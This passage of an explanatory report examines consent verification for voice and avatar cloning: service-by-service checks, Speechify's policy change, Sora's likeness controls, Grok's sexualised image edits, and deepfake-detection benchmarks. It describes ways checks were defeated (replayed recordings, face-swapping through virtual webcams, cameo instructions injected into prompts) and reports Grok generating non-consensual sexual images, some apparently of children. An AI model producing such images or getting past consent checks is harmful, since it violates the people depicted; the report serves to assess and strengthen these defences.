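Review matters most for people who can't take the spoken test. Descript refuses to clone anyone who has died or can't record the consent statement. xAI advertises its clones for people who have lost the ability to speak, but its standard process requires the person to read a phrase aloud.

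### What the named services do

Services change their checks often, so the date in the table matters as much as the method. "Undated" means the company's documentation has no date.

| Service | Date | What the service receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Undated | A fixed phrase and a separate sample | The exact words, and that the speaker is the same |
| Google Cloud, Chirp 3 | Undated | A fixed phrase and up to ten seconds of reference audio | That the customer used Google's script |
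| Microsoft, professional voice | 2026 | A statement naming the speaker and company, and training audio | The names, and that the speaker is the same |
| Speechify | September 2026 | A single-use challenge phrase and a separate sample | The words, and that the speaker is the same |
| xAI, through its website | May 2026 | A live phrase and a longer recording | The words, and that the speaker is the same |
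| Hugging Face, demonstration | October 2025 | A new consent sentence, through a microphone | The words. The clone comes from this recording |
| Descript | November 2026 | A fixed statement, live or uploaded | The clone comes from this recording |
| Ahmed, for Resemble AI | April 2024 | A consent clip and other recordings | That the speaker is the same |
| ElevenLabs, professional clones | Undated | Lines read into a microphone, and training audio | The reading, with staff review if it fails |
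| ConductAtlas, on ElevenLabs' policy | Undated | The customer's promise | Nothing comparable |

A company may check consent more strictly on one route to creating a voice than on another. According to the developer guide for xAI's *Custom Voices*, large business customers can create a voice by sending a request that requires only an audio file, and the guide lists no field for the passphrase. Resemble AI's example for its quick clones contains only a name and the address of an audio file, although Ahmed told senators that the company required a consent clip. Either company may collect consent at another step or through a contract. A business that relies on these checks should ask which routes they cover.

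### A request from recording to refusal

Suppose Marlow Audio, the invented publisher in Helen Price's consent record, uses Speechify to clone her voice. The process has five steps:

1. Marlow records a sample of Helen's voice, 10 to 30 seconds of clean speech.
2. When Helen is at the microphone, Marlow's software sends her full name to Speechify, which returns a phrase, an identification number and an expiry time.
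3. Helen reads the phrase exactly as it appears. The recording must last 5 to 30 seconds.
4. Marlow sends the sample, the recording and the identification number together in a single request.
5. Speechify transcribes the recording, compares the words with its phrase and compares the speaker with the sample. If both match, it returns a voice that Marlow can use, and it keeps the recording as evidence.

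Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* lists a separate error code for each way that the consent step can fail:

| Error code | How Marlow might cause it | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| `consent_verification_required` | Its old software sends only Helen's name and email | Updating the software |
| `consent_recording_unusable` | Helen's microphone was muted | A new recording |
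| `consent_phrase_mismatch` | Helen skipped a word, or Marlow sent an old interview | Helen reads a new phrase |
| `consent_speaker_mismatch` | A producer read the phrase for her | Helen reads a new phrase herself |

The sample provides the voice to clone, and the consent recording shows that the speaker agrees. If Marlow uploads an old interview with Helen as the sample and Helen reads the consent phrase, the request should pass, because she is present and agreeing. If Marlow uses the interview as the consent recording, the request fails because the interview doesn't contain the phrase.

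Under Speechify's *Voice Cloning API*, a refused request still uses up the challenge, so Helen needs a new phrase for each attempt. The rule is inconvenient for her but good, because without it a fraudster could edit one fake recording repeatedly until it passed. A lost connection could also force her to read a second time. To prevent that, Marlow can attach a key to the request, and Speechify will replay its original answer for 24 hours instead of running the check again.

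Before it checks consent, Speechify also refuses requests from places where it doesn't offer cloning. It determines the location from the address of the server that sends the request. If Marlow's server is in one state and Helen is in another, her location doesn't affect the result.

A successful request still doesn't show which uses Helen agreed to. Speechify's *Create Voice* has fields for the voice's name, gender and language, but none for Helen's novel, her ban on advertising or her end date. The clone belongs to Marlow's whole workspace, so a colleague of the producer who made it could use it in an advertisement without ever having seen the contract. Marlow therefore has to enforce Helen's limits itself.

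### Speechify's change and the clones it left alone

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, a US consumer group, complained that Speechify's reliance on customers' own statements gave no meaningful protection against unauthorised cloning. On 13 August Speechify announced a replacement that used a recorded phrase. At first its software checked only the words, so an account holder could read the phrase on the speaker's behalf and pass. Speechify closed that gap by refusing recordings in a different voice from the sample, according to an entry in its API changelog dated 16 August.

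Speechify switched the old method off for every customer and every version of its interface on 23 September, 41 days after the announcement, although it normally gives customers 12 months to adapt. It said that cloning a voice without checking the speaker's agreement was a safety liability. The short notice forced customers to rewrite working software, but a year's notice would have given fraudsters another year to use the weaker method.

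Existing clones kept working, probably because the new check applies only when a customer creates a voice. For an old clone, Speechify also holds only a name and an email address that the customer typed in, so it has no recording of the speaker to check. Verifying these voices would require every speaker to record the phrase, and customers would lose voices in finished products if a former employee didn't reply.

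Keeping the old clones leaves a serious gap, because anyone who cloned a stranger before 23 September can keep generating new speech. Speechify could have set a later deadline for existing voices and frozen any that remained unverified, while letting customers keep the audio they had already made. It could also have emailed the addresses on file, although a fraudster would have supplied their own. Some genuine speakers will have died or lost their voices since they agreed, and staff would have to review those cases by hand.

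## Checking that the person in an image or video has consented

Some companies sell avatars, synthetic presenters that look like a real person and speak whatever the customer types. Their consent checks resemble those of the voice services but also use video. The customer supplies a photograph or footage of the subject. The subject then records a short video agreeing to be cloned, and software compares the face in that video with the one the customer supplied.

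### What the camera adds

Face matching works like speaker matching, but with an encoder for faces instead of voices. Dim lighting or a low-quality webcam can lower the match score, so the check sometimes rejects the real person.

A face match alone proves little, because anyone with a photograph of the subject could hold it up to the camera. The service also needs a liveness check, commonly a spoken code. The avatar company HeyGen ends its consent script with four letters, according to its *Digital Twin Creation Error Codes*. There are $26^4$, or 456,976, possible codes, so an old recording would almost never contain the right one. Some services ask the subject to turn their head, because a flat photograph has no side view. Software can also check that the lips move in time with the sound.

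These tests are much weaker against face-swapping software, which can put the subject's face on an impostor who reads the code and turns their head. The impostor can send the altered video to the browser through virtual webcam software. HeyGen refuses consent videos that contain AI-generated material, but it has to detect that material first.

### What the avatar services require

HeyGen requires a new consent video for every avatar made from footage. *Recording your Consent Video* explains that the subject can record it on a webcam or scan a QR code and use their own phone, so they don't need to be with the customer. Business customers on the Enterprise plan may upload a file instead, which loses much of the protection of live recording. HeyGen may bar an account from making avatars after three failed attempts.

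HeyGen's software sends any face it recognises as a celebrity's to a human reviewer. This slows down real celebrities, but it is sensible because fraudsters have so much footage of famous people.

Matching creates biometric data, as it does for voices. According to HeyGen's *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024), last updated in May 2026, the company asks for consent first and deletes the measurements used for matching, typically within minutes. HeyGen keeps the separate face data behind the avatar while the avatar is active, subject to the three-year limit for Illinois residents, so it could again have to delete the data while a customer is still using the clone.

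Synthesia builds avatars from a single photograph. Its *Photo Avatars Content Moderation* requires the subject to read a passcode and say they understand that the avatar can generate videos. Reviewers may refuse a subject who seems confused or coerced, or a recording in which another person's presence makes it unclear who is consenting. This is one of the few published checks that look for intent in the subject's behaviour as well as their words. Reviewers could catch a parent speaking for a teenager, but probably not an employee who calmly consents for fear of losing their job.

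Synthesia doesn't let anyone upload a consent video, even if the footage for the avatar is old. According to Synthesia's *Create an Avatar*, an Enterprise customer can email a colleague a link, valid for seven days, to record an avatar. If the colleague later opens an account with the same email address, the avatar moves to that account and the customer loses access to it. This form of control is unusual, but a subject who never opens an account doesn't get it automatically.

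D-ID, another avatar company, checks that the voice matches as well as the face. But D-ID's *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar* says that the company saves the consent in the customer's account, where it can be reused for later avatars. Someone with access to the account could make a new avatar from other footage of the subject without asking them again. The face and voice would still match, but the subject might have agreed only to the first avatar.

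| Service | What the customer supplies | What the subject does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeyGen, from video | 30 seconds to 5 minutes of footage | Reads a script and code on camera | Enterprise customers may upload the consent |
| Synthesia, from a photo | One photograph | Reads a statement and passcode on camera | The subject doesn't approve each video |
| D-ID | Footage | Reads a script and passcode on camera | The consent is reusable |
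| HeyGen, from a photo | One photograph | Nothing, in the published steps | The customer is responsible for consent |
| Vyond, from a photo | One photograph | Nothing | The customer ticks a box |

HeyGen's published procedure is stricter for footage than for a photograph, although a stranger is more likely to have a photograph. HeyGen's *How to Get Started with Photo Avatars* tells users to upload a photo and mentions no consent video. HeyGen's developer guide also goes straight from uploading a portrait to generating a video. HeyGen may run checks that these guides leave out, and its *Content Moderation Policy* requires the customer to get the subject's explicit consent. Vyond, which makes business videos, relies on a ticked box, as its *Tips for Photo to Avatar* explains.

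### Sora's likeness controls

OpenAI tried verified consent in a consumer product. Its Sora app, launched on 30 September 2025, generated short videos with sound and let users share them in a feed. Its cameos feature let people put themselves and their friends in those videos.

TIME (2025) reported that users enrolled by recording a short video in the app, which scanned their face and ran a liveness check. The software developer Simon Willison reported that users had to read out a sequence of numbers. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app at launch refused all video uploads and photographs of realistic people, and blocked the generation of videos of real people who had not enrolled. These restrictions were meant to protect private people without requiring them to do anything.

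Subjects could keep their likeness to themselves, share it with friends or open it to everyone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The influencer and boxer Jake Paul let the public use his. OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that subjects could withdraw access at any time, and could see and delete any video of themselves, including other people's drafts. The voice services rarely offer such controls. A narrator whose clone sits in a customer's workspace normally can't see what the customer types.

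Those settings controlled who could use a likeness but did much less to limit what they could do with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was surprised to learn that people "don't want their cameo to say offensive things", as quoted in Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?*. This preference isn't very surprising, since a person who lets friends make a joke about them hasn't agreed to every joke.

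Subjects could write instructions for their Sora cameo, such as always wearing a fedora. Willison wrote that another developer, Theo Browne, found that Sora seemed to add this text directly to the video's prompt. A subject could therefore use the instructions to change other parts of a friend's video, and a written restriction was only one more instruction to the model. By March 2026 OpenAI had added a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to the subject's appearance.

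OpenAI also had filters for harmful content. When it tested the filters with prompts designed to defeat them, they blocked 98.4% of sexual content that used a person's likeness. These tests did not cover whether an impostor could enrol as someone else. Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, told TIME that it had got past the impersonation safeguards within 24 hours.

### Public figures and the dead

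Sora was meant to block living public figures unless they enrolled, but users found ways around the limits within hours of the public launch. In a statement quoted by MPR News (2025), the talent agency UTA demanded control and payment for its clients. The actor Bryan Cranston's likeness had appeared in Sora videos without his agreement, and on 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several agencies. OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections for people who hadn't opted in.

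Dead people couldn't enrol, but the app let users depict many of them. WYSU (2025) reported that users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police. OpenAI paused depictions of King on 16 October, after complaints from his estate. Fortune (2025) reported that other estates could also ask OpenAI to exclude a person's likeness.

OpenAI defended the general rule by citing the free speech interest in depicting historical figures. A student making a film about the Montgomery bus boycott would indeed struggle if every figure in it needed an heir's signature. But the rule protected dead people only on request, although it protected living people by default. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, objects that families then have to search for misuse themselves. A compromise would allow historical scenes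 but refuse realistic videos that make a dead person say or do something degrading, though software would often misjudge satire.

### From verified consent to a promise, and then closure

OpenAI later relaxed its ban on photographs. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, describes letting users animate photos of family and friends if they first attested that the people pictured had agreed. These videos faced stricter content rules than videos made with an enrolled likeness, which OpenAI had by then renamed a "character". They always carried a watermark when shared.

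Someone who has only promised that the subject consented can do less than someone whose subject has been verified, which is a reasonable way to combine weak and strong evidence. But the limits have to cover more than nudity and violence, because a fake video of a neighbour shoplifting contains neither and could still do serious damage.

The day after publishing this policy, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora (AP, 2026). *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) attributes the closure to a narrower focus and a shortage of computing power. Field (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that OpenAI would also wind down a $1 billion deal with Disney. These reports do not show that verified consent was too expensive or that users rejected it.

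OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April and scheduled the developer interface to close on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. It said it would delete users' data after any final export period, but it can't delete videos that people have downloaded. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI may bring the product back. If it does, people who enrolled before should have to enrol again, because they agreed to a product that no longer exists.

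### Grok and the photographs other people posted

xAI's chatbot, Grok, required nothing from the subject. In late December 2025 the social network X, which xAI owned, added a button that let users edit images in other people's posts. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok often posted the result publicly under the original picture, where she and her followers could see it. Some of the images appeared to show children.

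The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and scaled up the results. The New York Times used a different method and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The Center's estimate includes images that users may have generated from text alone, so it doesn't show how many real people had their photographs altered. Even if only a tenth of the images showed real people, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

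On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Payment details made users easier to trace but did not show whether the people pictured had consented. On 14 January X said it had blocked Grok's account on the network from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal.

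Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the subject had not agreed. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round, even though consent is easiest to check when the user admits there is none.

Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the EU's law on large online platforms. California's attorney general also began an investigation and demanded that xAI stop.

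Requiring a consent video would have prevented most of this, but so would refusing all requests to undress people in photographs. Refusing is cheaper and doesn't require anyone's biometric data. It would also turn away some adults who want such pictures of themselves, but that seems minor compared with the harm to the women in those replies.

### Why faces are harder than voices

Ordinary photo editing is the main obstacle to checking consent for every face. People brighten wedding pictures, remove strangers from holiday snaps and repair old portraits. Willison (2025) attributes the success of ChatGPT's image generator, which attracted 100 million new users in its first week, to people's love of making pictures of themselves, friends and family. It would be unreasonable to ask each of 80 wedding guests to read a code into a phone before someone adjusts the lighting in a photo. Few people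 edit recordings of their friends' voices, so a voice service loses less by requiring consent.

Consent is also harder to check when an image or video shows many people. A voice sample normally has one main speaker, but a street scene may show dozens of people, and even a careful service can miss them. Synthesia allows only one person in the foreground of avatar footage, but to make the result more natural it suggests including a colleague working at a desk in the background, who records no consent.

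A subject has little chance of keeping their face private. A clone needs only one picture, which may come from a school website or a company's staff page, and the subject may not have taken or posted it.

A service could therefore decide what proof to ask for based on the edit. Changing the lighting needs no proof, but making the person speak, move or appear somewhere new needs a consent video. The service should refuse requests to undress them. These rules are hard to apply because trying on a coat in a clothes shop's app and putting a stranger in a swimsuit are both changes of outfit, and software has to tell them apart from one photograph and a short request.

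### Finding clones and asking for their removal

YouTube's likeness detection tool helps people find clones of themselves that have already been published. It opened in October 2025 to creators in YouTube's partner programme, which shares advertising revenue with them. A creator submits a government identity document and a selfie video, and YouTube then looks for their face in new uploads and shows them the matches. The creator can ask YouTube to remove a video, but removal isn't automatic because YouTube also considers whether the video is parody or satire. In March 2026 YouTube extended the tool to a pilot group of politicians, officials and journalists.

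Likeness detection makes the subject prove who they are and requires no proof from the person who made the clone, which is the reverse of a consent check. The subject also gives the company a face template, though their complaint may be that other people copied their face. YouTube separately offers an avatar feature for which users record a selfie and their voice in the app, so creators should check which of the two they are agreeing to.

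Searching is also harder than checking a pair of faces. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. A consent check makes a single comparison, so false matches are rare. If the tool compares one creator's face with 10 million new faces a day, it will produce about ten false matches a day for that creator to review. YouTube could reduce these by requiring a closer match, but the tool would then miss more clones that look slightly different from the creator. The search also has to measure the faces of people who never enrolled, which raises the same legal problem as a no-go list.

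The tool works best for a creator whose face appears in fake advertisements on YouTube itself. It can't find a video sent through a private messaging app or used in a live call to an accountant, and at launch a schoolteacher without a channel couldn't use it at all. Removal also comes after people have watched the video, and some may have saved it. So the tool is a useful backstop for clones made with software that doesn't check consent, but it doesn't replace a cloning service's own check.

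Publishers can also ask for proof of consent before publishing a clone. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* require contributors to its stock image library to provide a model release, a signed permission from the person shown, for any AI-generated picture based on an identifiable person. Contributors whose pictures only happen to resemble someone must certify that the person is fictional. These rules apply to people who want to sell their pictures and don't affect private photo editing. However, they depend on contributors being honest, and someone making a clone to humiliate a former partner has no reason to submit it to a stock library.

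## How often consent checks fail

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning services. Its researchers chose free or cheap services that took different approaches to misuse, then tried to clone a staff member's voice on each one using recordings anyone could find online. Justin Brookman, the organisation's head of technology policy, told US senators in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025) that four of the services had no technical check for consent and that the researchers easily made a clone on each of them.

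| Service | What it required before cloning | Result | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | An attestation | A clone | $5 |
| Speechify | An attestation | A clone | Free |
| PlayHT | An attestation | A clone | Free |
| Lovo | An attestation | A clone | Free |
| Resemble AI | A live recording | A clone, but a poor one | $1 |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | No easy clone, but a known weakness | Free |

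The prices come from NBC Miami, which also reports that the researchers got past Resemble's check by playing a recording from a computer instead of speaking. Speaker matching would not have stopped them, because the voice on the recording was the staff member's. According to IT Brew, the researchers did not find the clone "compelling", so the workaround did reduce its quality somewhat. Brookman testified that Resemble, like Descript, had customers speak a specific phrase. If so, Resemble's software probably wasn't checking the words.

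Descript's weakness was that a customer could produce the consent statement with a different cloning tool.

These results show which services had a check in early 2025 but can't show how often a check fails, because the researchers used only one person's voice. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, the assessment also relied partly on the companies' own answers to questions, and not all of them replied.

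### What the companies said and changed

ElevenLabs replied that it was adding signed metadata to its audio and already had customer screening, a spoken test and a no-go list of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Little of this would have protected the Consumer Reports employee, because metadata labels a clone after someone has made it, the spoken test doesn't cover instant clones, and the employee was not a public figure.

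Resemble told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. Descript now builds the clone from the consent statement itself. A customer could still fake the statement with a synthetic voice, but would only get a copy of the voice they already had.

Speechify never answered Consumer Reports' questions, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). By the time the Federation tested Speechify's studio product, it showed customers a script to read aloud. The testers played a recording that didn't match the script, and the software accepted it. They also cloned President Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone read the message from the New Hampshire robocall. Speechify later added a phrase check that should block both recordings.

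### Matching errors and fake speech

To stop synthetic consent recordings, a service needs transcription, speaker matching, and a detector that estimates whether a recording came from a person or a speech generator.

Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of such software by its equal error rate, measured at the threshold where it accepts fakes as often as it rejects honest speakers. A rate of 5% means that the software accepts 5% of fakes and rejects 5% of honest speakers, while random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

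The largest public test is ASVspoof, a series of contests in detecting fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which more than 50 teams entered. The main test contained about 139,000 genuine recordings and 542,000 fake ones, and none of its 16 types of attack appeared in the training data.

The organisers also ran an ordinary speaker-matching system on the recordings. Its equal error rate was 5% when the impostors were other people, and much higher when they used synthetic speech. The organisers scored whole systems on a combined error score that counts rejected genuine speakers, accepted strangers and accepted fakes. A system that accepts everyone scores 1. Speaker matching alone scored 0.69, and the best entry, which added fake-speech detection, scored 0.08. A service that only matches voices therefore lacks most of the available protection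 against synthetic speech.

### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

On detection alone, the best team reached an equal error rate of 2.59%, and the median entry in the same category reached about 6.7%. These teams could use outside recordings and large pre-trained speech models. Among teams limited to the contest's own training data, the best result was 8.61%. Two detectors that had done well in earlier contests had equal error rates of 29% and 36%.

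The attacks in the test were new to the teams, but the genuine speech was of a familiar kind, English audiobooks read by volunteers. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in a second paper on *ASVspoof 5*, therefore ran four of the five best detectors on other collections. The detectors had error rates between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample of the contest's own recordings. On the other collections, the error rates were as high as 26.6%, and all were above 10% except for one of 6.85%, on clips of celebrities and politicians from the internet.

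The detectors also scored between 10% and 12% on fakes from 2015, which sound crude today. An unfamiliar generator is therefore a problem for a detector even if it is old, and a new generator isn't always harder to detect. *RVCBench* (2026), which tests many cloning models, reports these equal error rates for three detectors:

| Cloning model | AASIST | SQ-LLM | HuBERT-ECAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OZSpeech | 0% | 2% | 1% |
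| Higgs | 34% | 37% | 17% |
| Higgs TTS3 | 5% | 10% | 4% |
| Spark-TTS | 48% | 42% | 29% |
| CosyVoice | 57% | 34% | 26% |

All three detectors performed much better on Higgs TTS3 than on the model listed simply as Higgs. AASIST was perfect on OZSpeech and worse than chance on CosyVoice, so a service could learn very little from its average score.

Other studies found similar gaps. In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025), the best detector had an error rate of 0.82% on a standard test, but on some newer generators many detectors had error rates close to 50% and others passed 60%. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors classified between 48% and 63% of clips correctly on a test where guessing would get half right. One of them labelled every clip as fake. Neural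 Defend sells a competing detector, so it has a reason to stress how badly the free ones do, but its results fit the independent ones.

Training detectors on more varied data helps. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on a wide mix of sources, which also did well on nine commercial voice services that were not in its training data. Generator companies can help by sharing their output. ElevenLabs has given the detection company Reality Defender more than 295 hours of synthetic speech, about a fifth of Reality Defender's training data according to Biometric Update. This should make ElevenLabs' voices easier to detect, but a fraudster can choose another generator.

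Services can also combine several detectors, as most of the best ASVspoof teams did. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) supports this approach, because the four detection methods it compares failed on different generators. But Wang and colleagues warn that the leading detectors increasingly share the same basic design, so a service that combines three of them may find that all three miss the same fakes.

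It is less clear whether better training can eventually solve the problem. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that some genuine and synthetic recordings are so similar that every detector must make some errors. The argument seems right for a short clip from an unknown source. Detection is easier in a consent check, because the service chooses the sentence, its length and the recording method, and can ask for another recording if the score is borderline. This should lower the minimum error rate, though nobody has shown by how much.

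Human listeners wouldn't make up the difference by themselves. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), their detection rate was 61% to 66% on commercial voices and systems built like language models, and 75% to 77% on older systems and flow-matching systems, which turn random noise into speech step by step. Flow matching was among the hardest techniques for software to detect in the arms-race study, so a reviewer and a detector together may catch fakes that either would miss alone.

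### Choosing a threshold in advance

An equal error rate makes a detector look better than it would be in a real service, because finding the threshold that gives this rate requires knowing which recordings are fake. A real service has to set its threshold beforehand.

ASVspoof 5 also tested detectors at a preset threshold. The organisers set it at about −0.64, on a scale where negative scores suggest a fake. The winning detector gave scores only between 0 and 1, so it passed every recording, including every fake. The third-placed detector, whose scores were on the right scale, kept most of its accuracy at the preset threshold.

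Wang and colleagues show that a one-line formula for rescaling the scores removes most of the winner's problem. But a service that bought the detector for its headline figure and didn't test the threshold would have had no protection. Before relying on a detector, a service should measure both kinds of error at its chosen threshold, on recordings made through its own website or app. Detectors also did worse on audio compressed to telephone quality, and worse still on audio compressed by a neural network.

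### Faces

Face checks also accept some fakes and reject some real people, but the speech figures don't apply to them. The international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107, covers fakes presented to the camera, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. A system can do very well on these tests and still accept a swapped face sent through virtual webcam software, because the fake was never in front of a camera. Reality Defender got past Sora's safeguards, which shows that a check on a popular app can fail, but calculating a failure rate would require counting the failed attempts as well.

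The speech contests have the opposite gap. ASVspoof 5 fed its recordings straight into the software, so its results don't cover recordings played through a loudspeaker, which is how Consumer Reports got past Resemble's consent check. The recording Consumer Reports played was also genuine speech, so a detector that looks only for synthetic speech would probably have accepted it.

A service that compares error rates for voice and face checks should ask which attacks each figure covers. It should also be wary of multiplying the two rates to estimate how many fakes would pass both checks. If each check misses 10% of fakes and their errors are independent, only 1% would pass both. The true figure is likely to be higher, because a fraudster with good face-swapping software probably has a good voice clone too.

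### What the errors mean for 100,000 requests

Suppose that a service receives 100,000 cloning requests and 1,000 of them come with faked consent. These are invented numbers. The detector misses 10% of fakes and rejects 2% of honest speakers, so it:

- passes 100 fakes and catches 900
- turns away 1,980 of the 99,000 honest speakers

Altogether it rejects 2,880 requests, and only 900 of those, or about 31%, are fakes. The rest come from honest speakers, who outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them leads to many wrongful rejections.

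The other rows in the next table use equal error rates close to those from ASVspoof 5, with the same 1,000 fakes.

| Fakes missed | Honest speakers rejected | Fakes passed | Honest people turned away | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 100 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 4% (the contest's own data) | 4% | 40 | 3,960 | 20% |
| 15% (typical of other collections) | 15% | 150 | 14,850 | 5% |
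| 27% (the worst result) | 27% | 270 | 26,730 | 3% |

A company is unlikely to reject 15,000 honest customers to catch 850 fakes. It would lower the threshold, and more fakes would pass. Unfamiliar generators therefore probably lead to missed fakes rather than many customer complaints, which makes the failure harder for the company to notice.

If the service allowed a second attempt and the errors on each attempt were independent, only about 40 honest speakers would fail twice, but the number of fakes that got through would rise from 100 to 190. The errors aren't independent, since someone with an unusual voice or a bad microphone will tend to fail again. The service could instead send all 2,880 rejections to staff, but at ten minutes each that would take 480 hours.

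The share of rejections that are correct depends as much on how many requests are faked as on the detector. With 100 fakes instead of 1,000, only about 4% of rejections would be correct. Researchers know little about the real share of fakes, and NBC Miami notes that there is little research even on how often scammers use cloned voices. When a check fails, a service should therefore offer another way to prove consent rather than treat the failure as evidence of fraud.

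### Who gets turned away

The 2% in the illustration is an average that can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 5,000 of the 99,000 honest speakers have an accent that the detector handles badly, and it rejects 8% of them, or 400 people. If it rejects about 1.7% of the other honest speakers, the overall rate is still 2%. The company's reports would look fine even though the detector was rejecting speakers with that accent almost five times as often as the rest.

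Evidence on language suggests that such gaps are likely. ASVspoof has always used English, and Wang and colleagues warn that a detector trained well on English may do worse in other languages. In the arms-race study, a strong detector had an equal error rate of 13% on a set of Chinese recordings, and a weaker one had 49%. Accents within English could cause similar but probably smaller problems. One remedy is to add accented synthetic English to the training data.

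For age and speech disorders, the mechanism is clearer than the numbers. The ASVspoof 5 results break errors down by type of attack and type of compression, not by who is speaking, and recordings by volunteer audiobook readers are unlikely to include many children or people with slurred speech. Each part of a consent check can fail such speakers for a different reason:

| Speaker | Likely problem |
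|---|---|
| Someone who stammers | The transcript contains repeated words, and the service requires an exact match |
| Someone with a strong regional accent | The transcription software mishears a word |
| A teenager whose voice has broken | The voice no longer matches last year's recording |
| Someone with a progressive illness | The voice has changed since the sample, and the speech may not resemble anything in the detector's training data |
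| Someone who uses noise-removal software | Processing leaves traces that look synthetic |

The problem in the last row also affects many people without disabilities. Wang and colleagues note that neural compression and speech enhancement can leave marks on genuine speech similar to those in fakes. As more phones and meeting apps clean up speech automatically, a detector that looks for these marks will reject more honest people.

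Better accuracy can't stop consent checks from refusing people who speak through a synthetic voice. If the young patient whose voice doctors restored wanted to use another service, she might record her consent with her clone. A perfect detector would correctly report that the recording was synthetic, and the service would refuse her even though she had agreed. She and many of the speakers in the table would need human review. A fraudster could also claim to have lost their voice to get an easier check, so the reviewer would still need evidence, such as a doctor's letter.

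Services can measure these gaps by testing each group separately, but the groups need to be large. If a service tests 100 people who stammer and the software rejects none of them, the true rejection rate could still be 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no rejections in about one such test in 20. A small company might test only a handful of volunteers, which would reveal only very high rejection rates.

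### What a beatable check is still worth

A determined attacker can pass most of these checks, but they block casual abuse, which may justify the trouble they cause honest people. Someone who wanted to embarrass a former partner or prank a colleague could have used one of the four attestation-only services for free or for a few dollars. A spoken check would have made that person forge a recording first.

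The extra cost per clone is small for a professional, but it can add up if the service limits attempts. Suppose each fake has a 10% chance of passing, and the service closes an account after three failures. Each account then gives the fraudster a 27% chance of getting a clone, so each clone takes nearly four accounts on average. The limit helps only if accounts are hard to open. In the Consumer Reports test, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name, an email address or both. Brookman recommends that companies collect credit card details so that they can trace fraudulent audio, which would also make repeat accounts more expensive to open than the first.

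Closing accounts after three failures penalizes honest people whose voices the software often rejects. If attempts are independent, someone rejected 2% of the time would almost never fail three times in a row, while someone rejected 60% of the time would do so more than a fifth of the time. A service should therefore pause the account and offer human review before closing it.

Steve Kramer's acquaintance sent back the fake Biden recordings 76 minutes after receiving the script. Forging a consent recording might have added only a few minutes, which would have made little difference. A delay of a day, such as the wait ElevenLabs imposes after repeated failures, could do more to disrupt a scam that depends on timing.

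The recording may be the most useful thing a consent check produces, because a detector that misses a fake today may catch it next year, after its developer has trained it on the generator that made it. A service that has kept its consent recordings, and has told speakers how long it will keep them, can run the new detector on them and freeze any clone whose consent recording now looks synthetic. The service would need to review each case, because most of the flagged recordings could be genuine, as in the illustration.

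## Deciding who may use a hosted cloning model

Any check will let some forged consent recordings through, so a developer also has to decide who may use the model. It can keep the model in the laboratory, offer only ready-made voices, work with a few partners, make customers apply, or sell access to anyone who signs up with an email address. Wider access helps people with a good reason to clone a voice, but it also gives fraudsters more chances to get a forgery past the check.

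### What a withheld model costs

In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a speech model that could imitate a voice from a two-second sample. According to The Stack, Meta released neither the model nor its code because of the risk of misuse, even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had committed the company to open-source AI. Microsoft also chose not to release its VALL-E 2 speech model, calling it "purely a research project" and saying it had no plans to put it in a product or give the public access.

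Microsoft's decision to withhold VALL-E 2 also keeps it from people it might help. On the same research page where it announced that nobody would get the model, Microsoft suggests that VALL-E 2 could generate speech for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, or with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually takes away the ability to speak.

Withholding a model protects people only until someone else offers the same ability. By 2026 anyone could download ZONOS3-Mini and clone voices on a phone. Meta and Microsoft may still have gained some time by withholding their models, which was useful if other people prepared. For example, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as a password.

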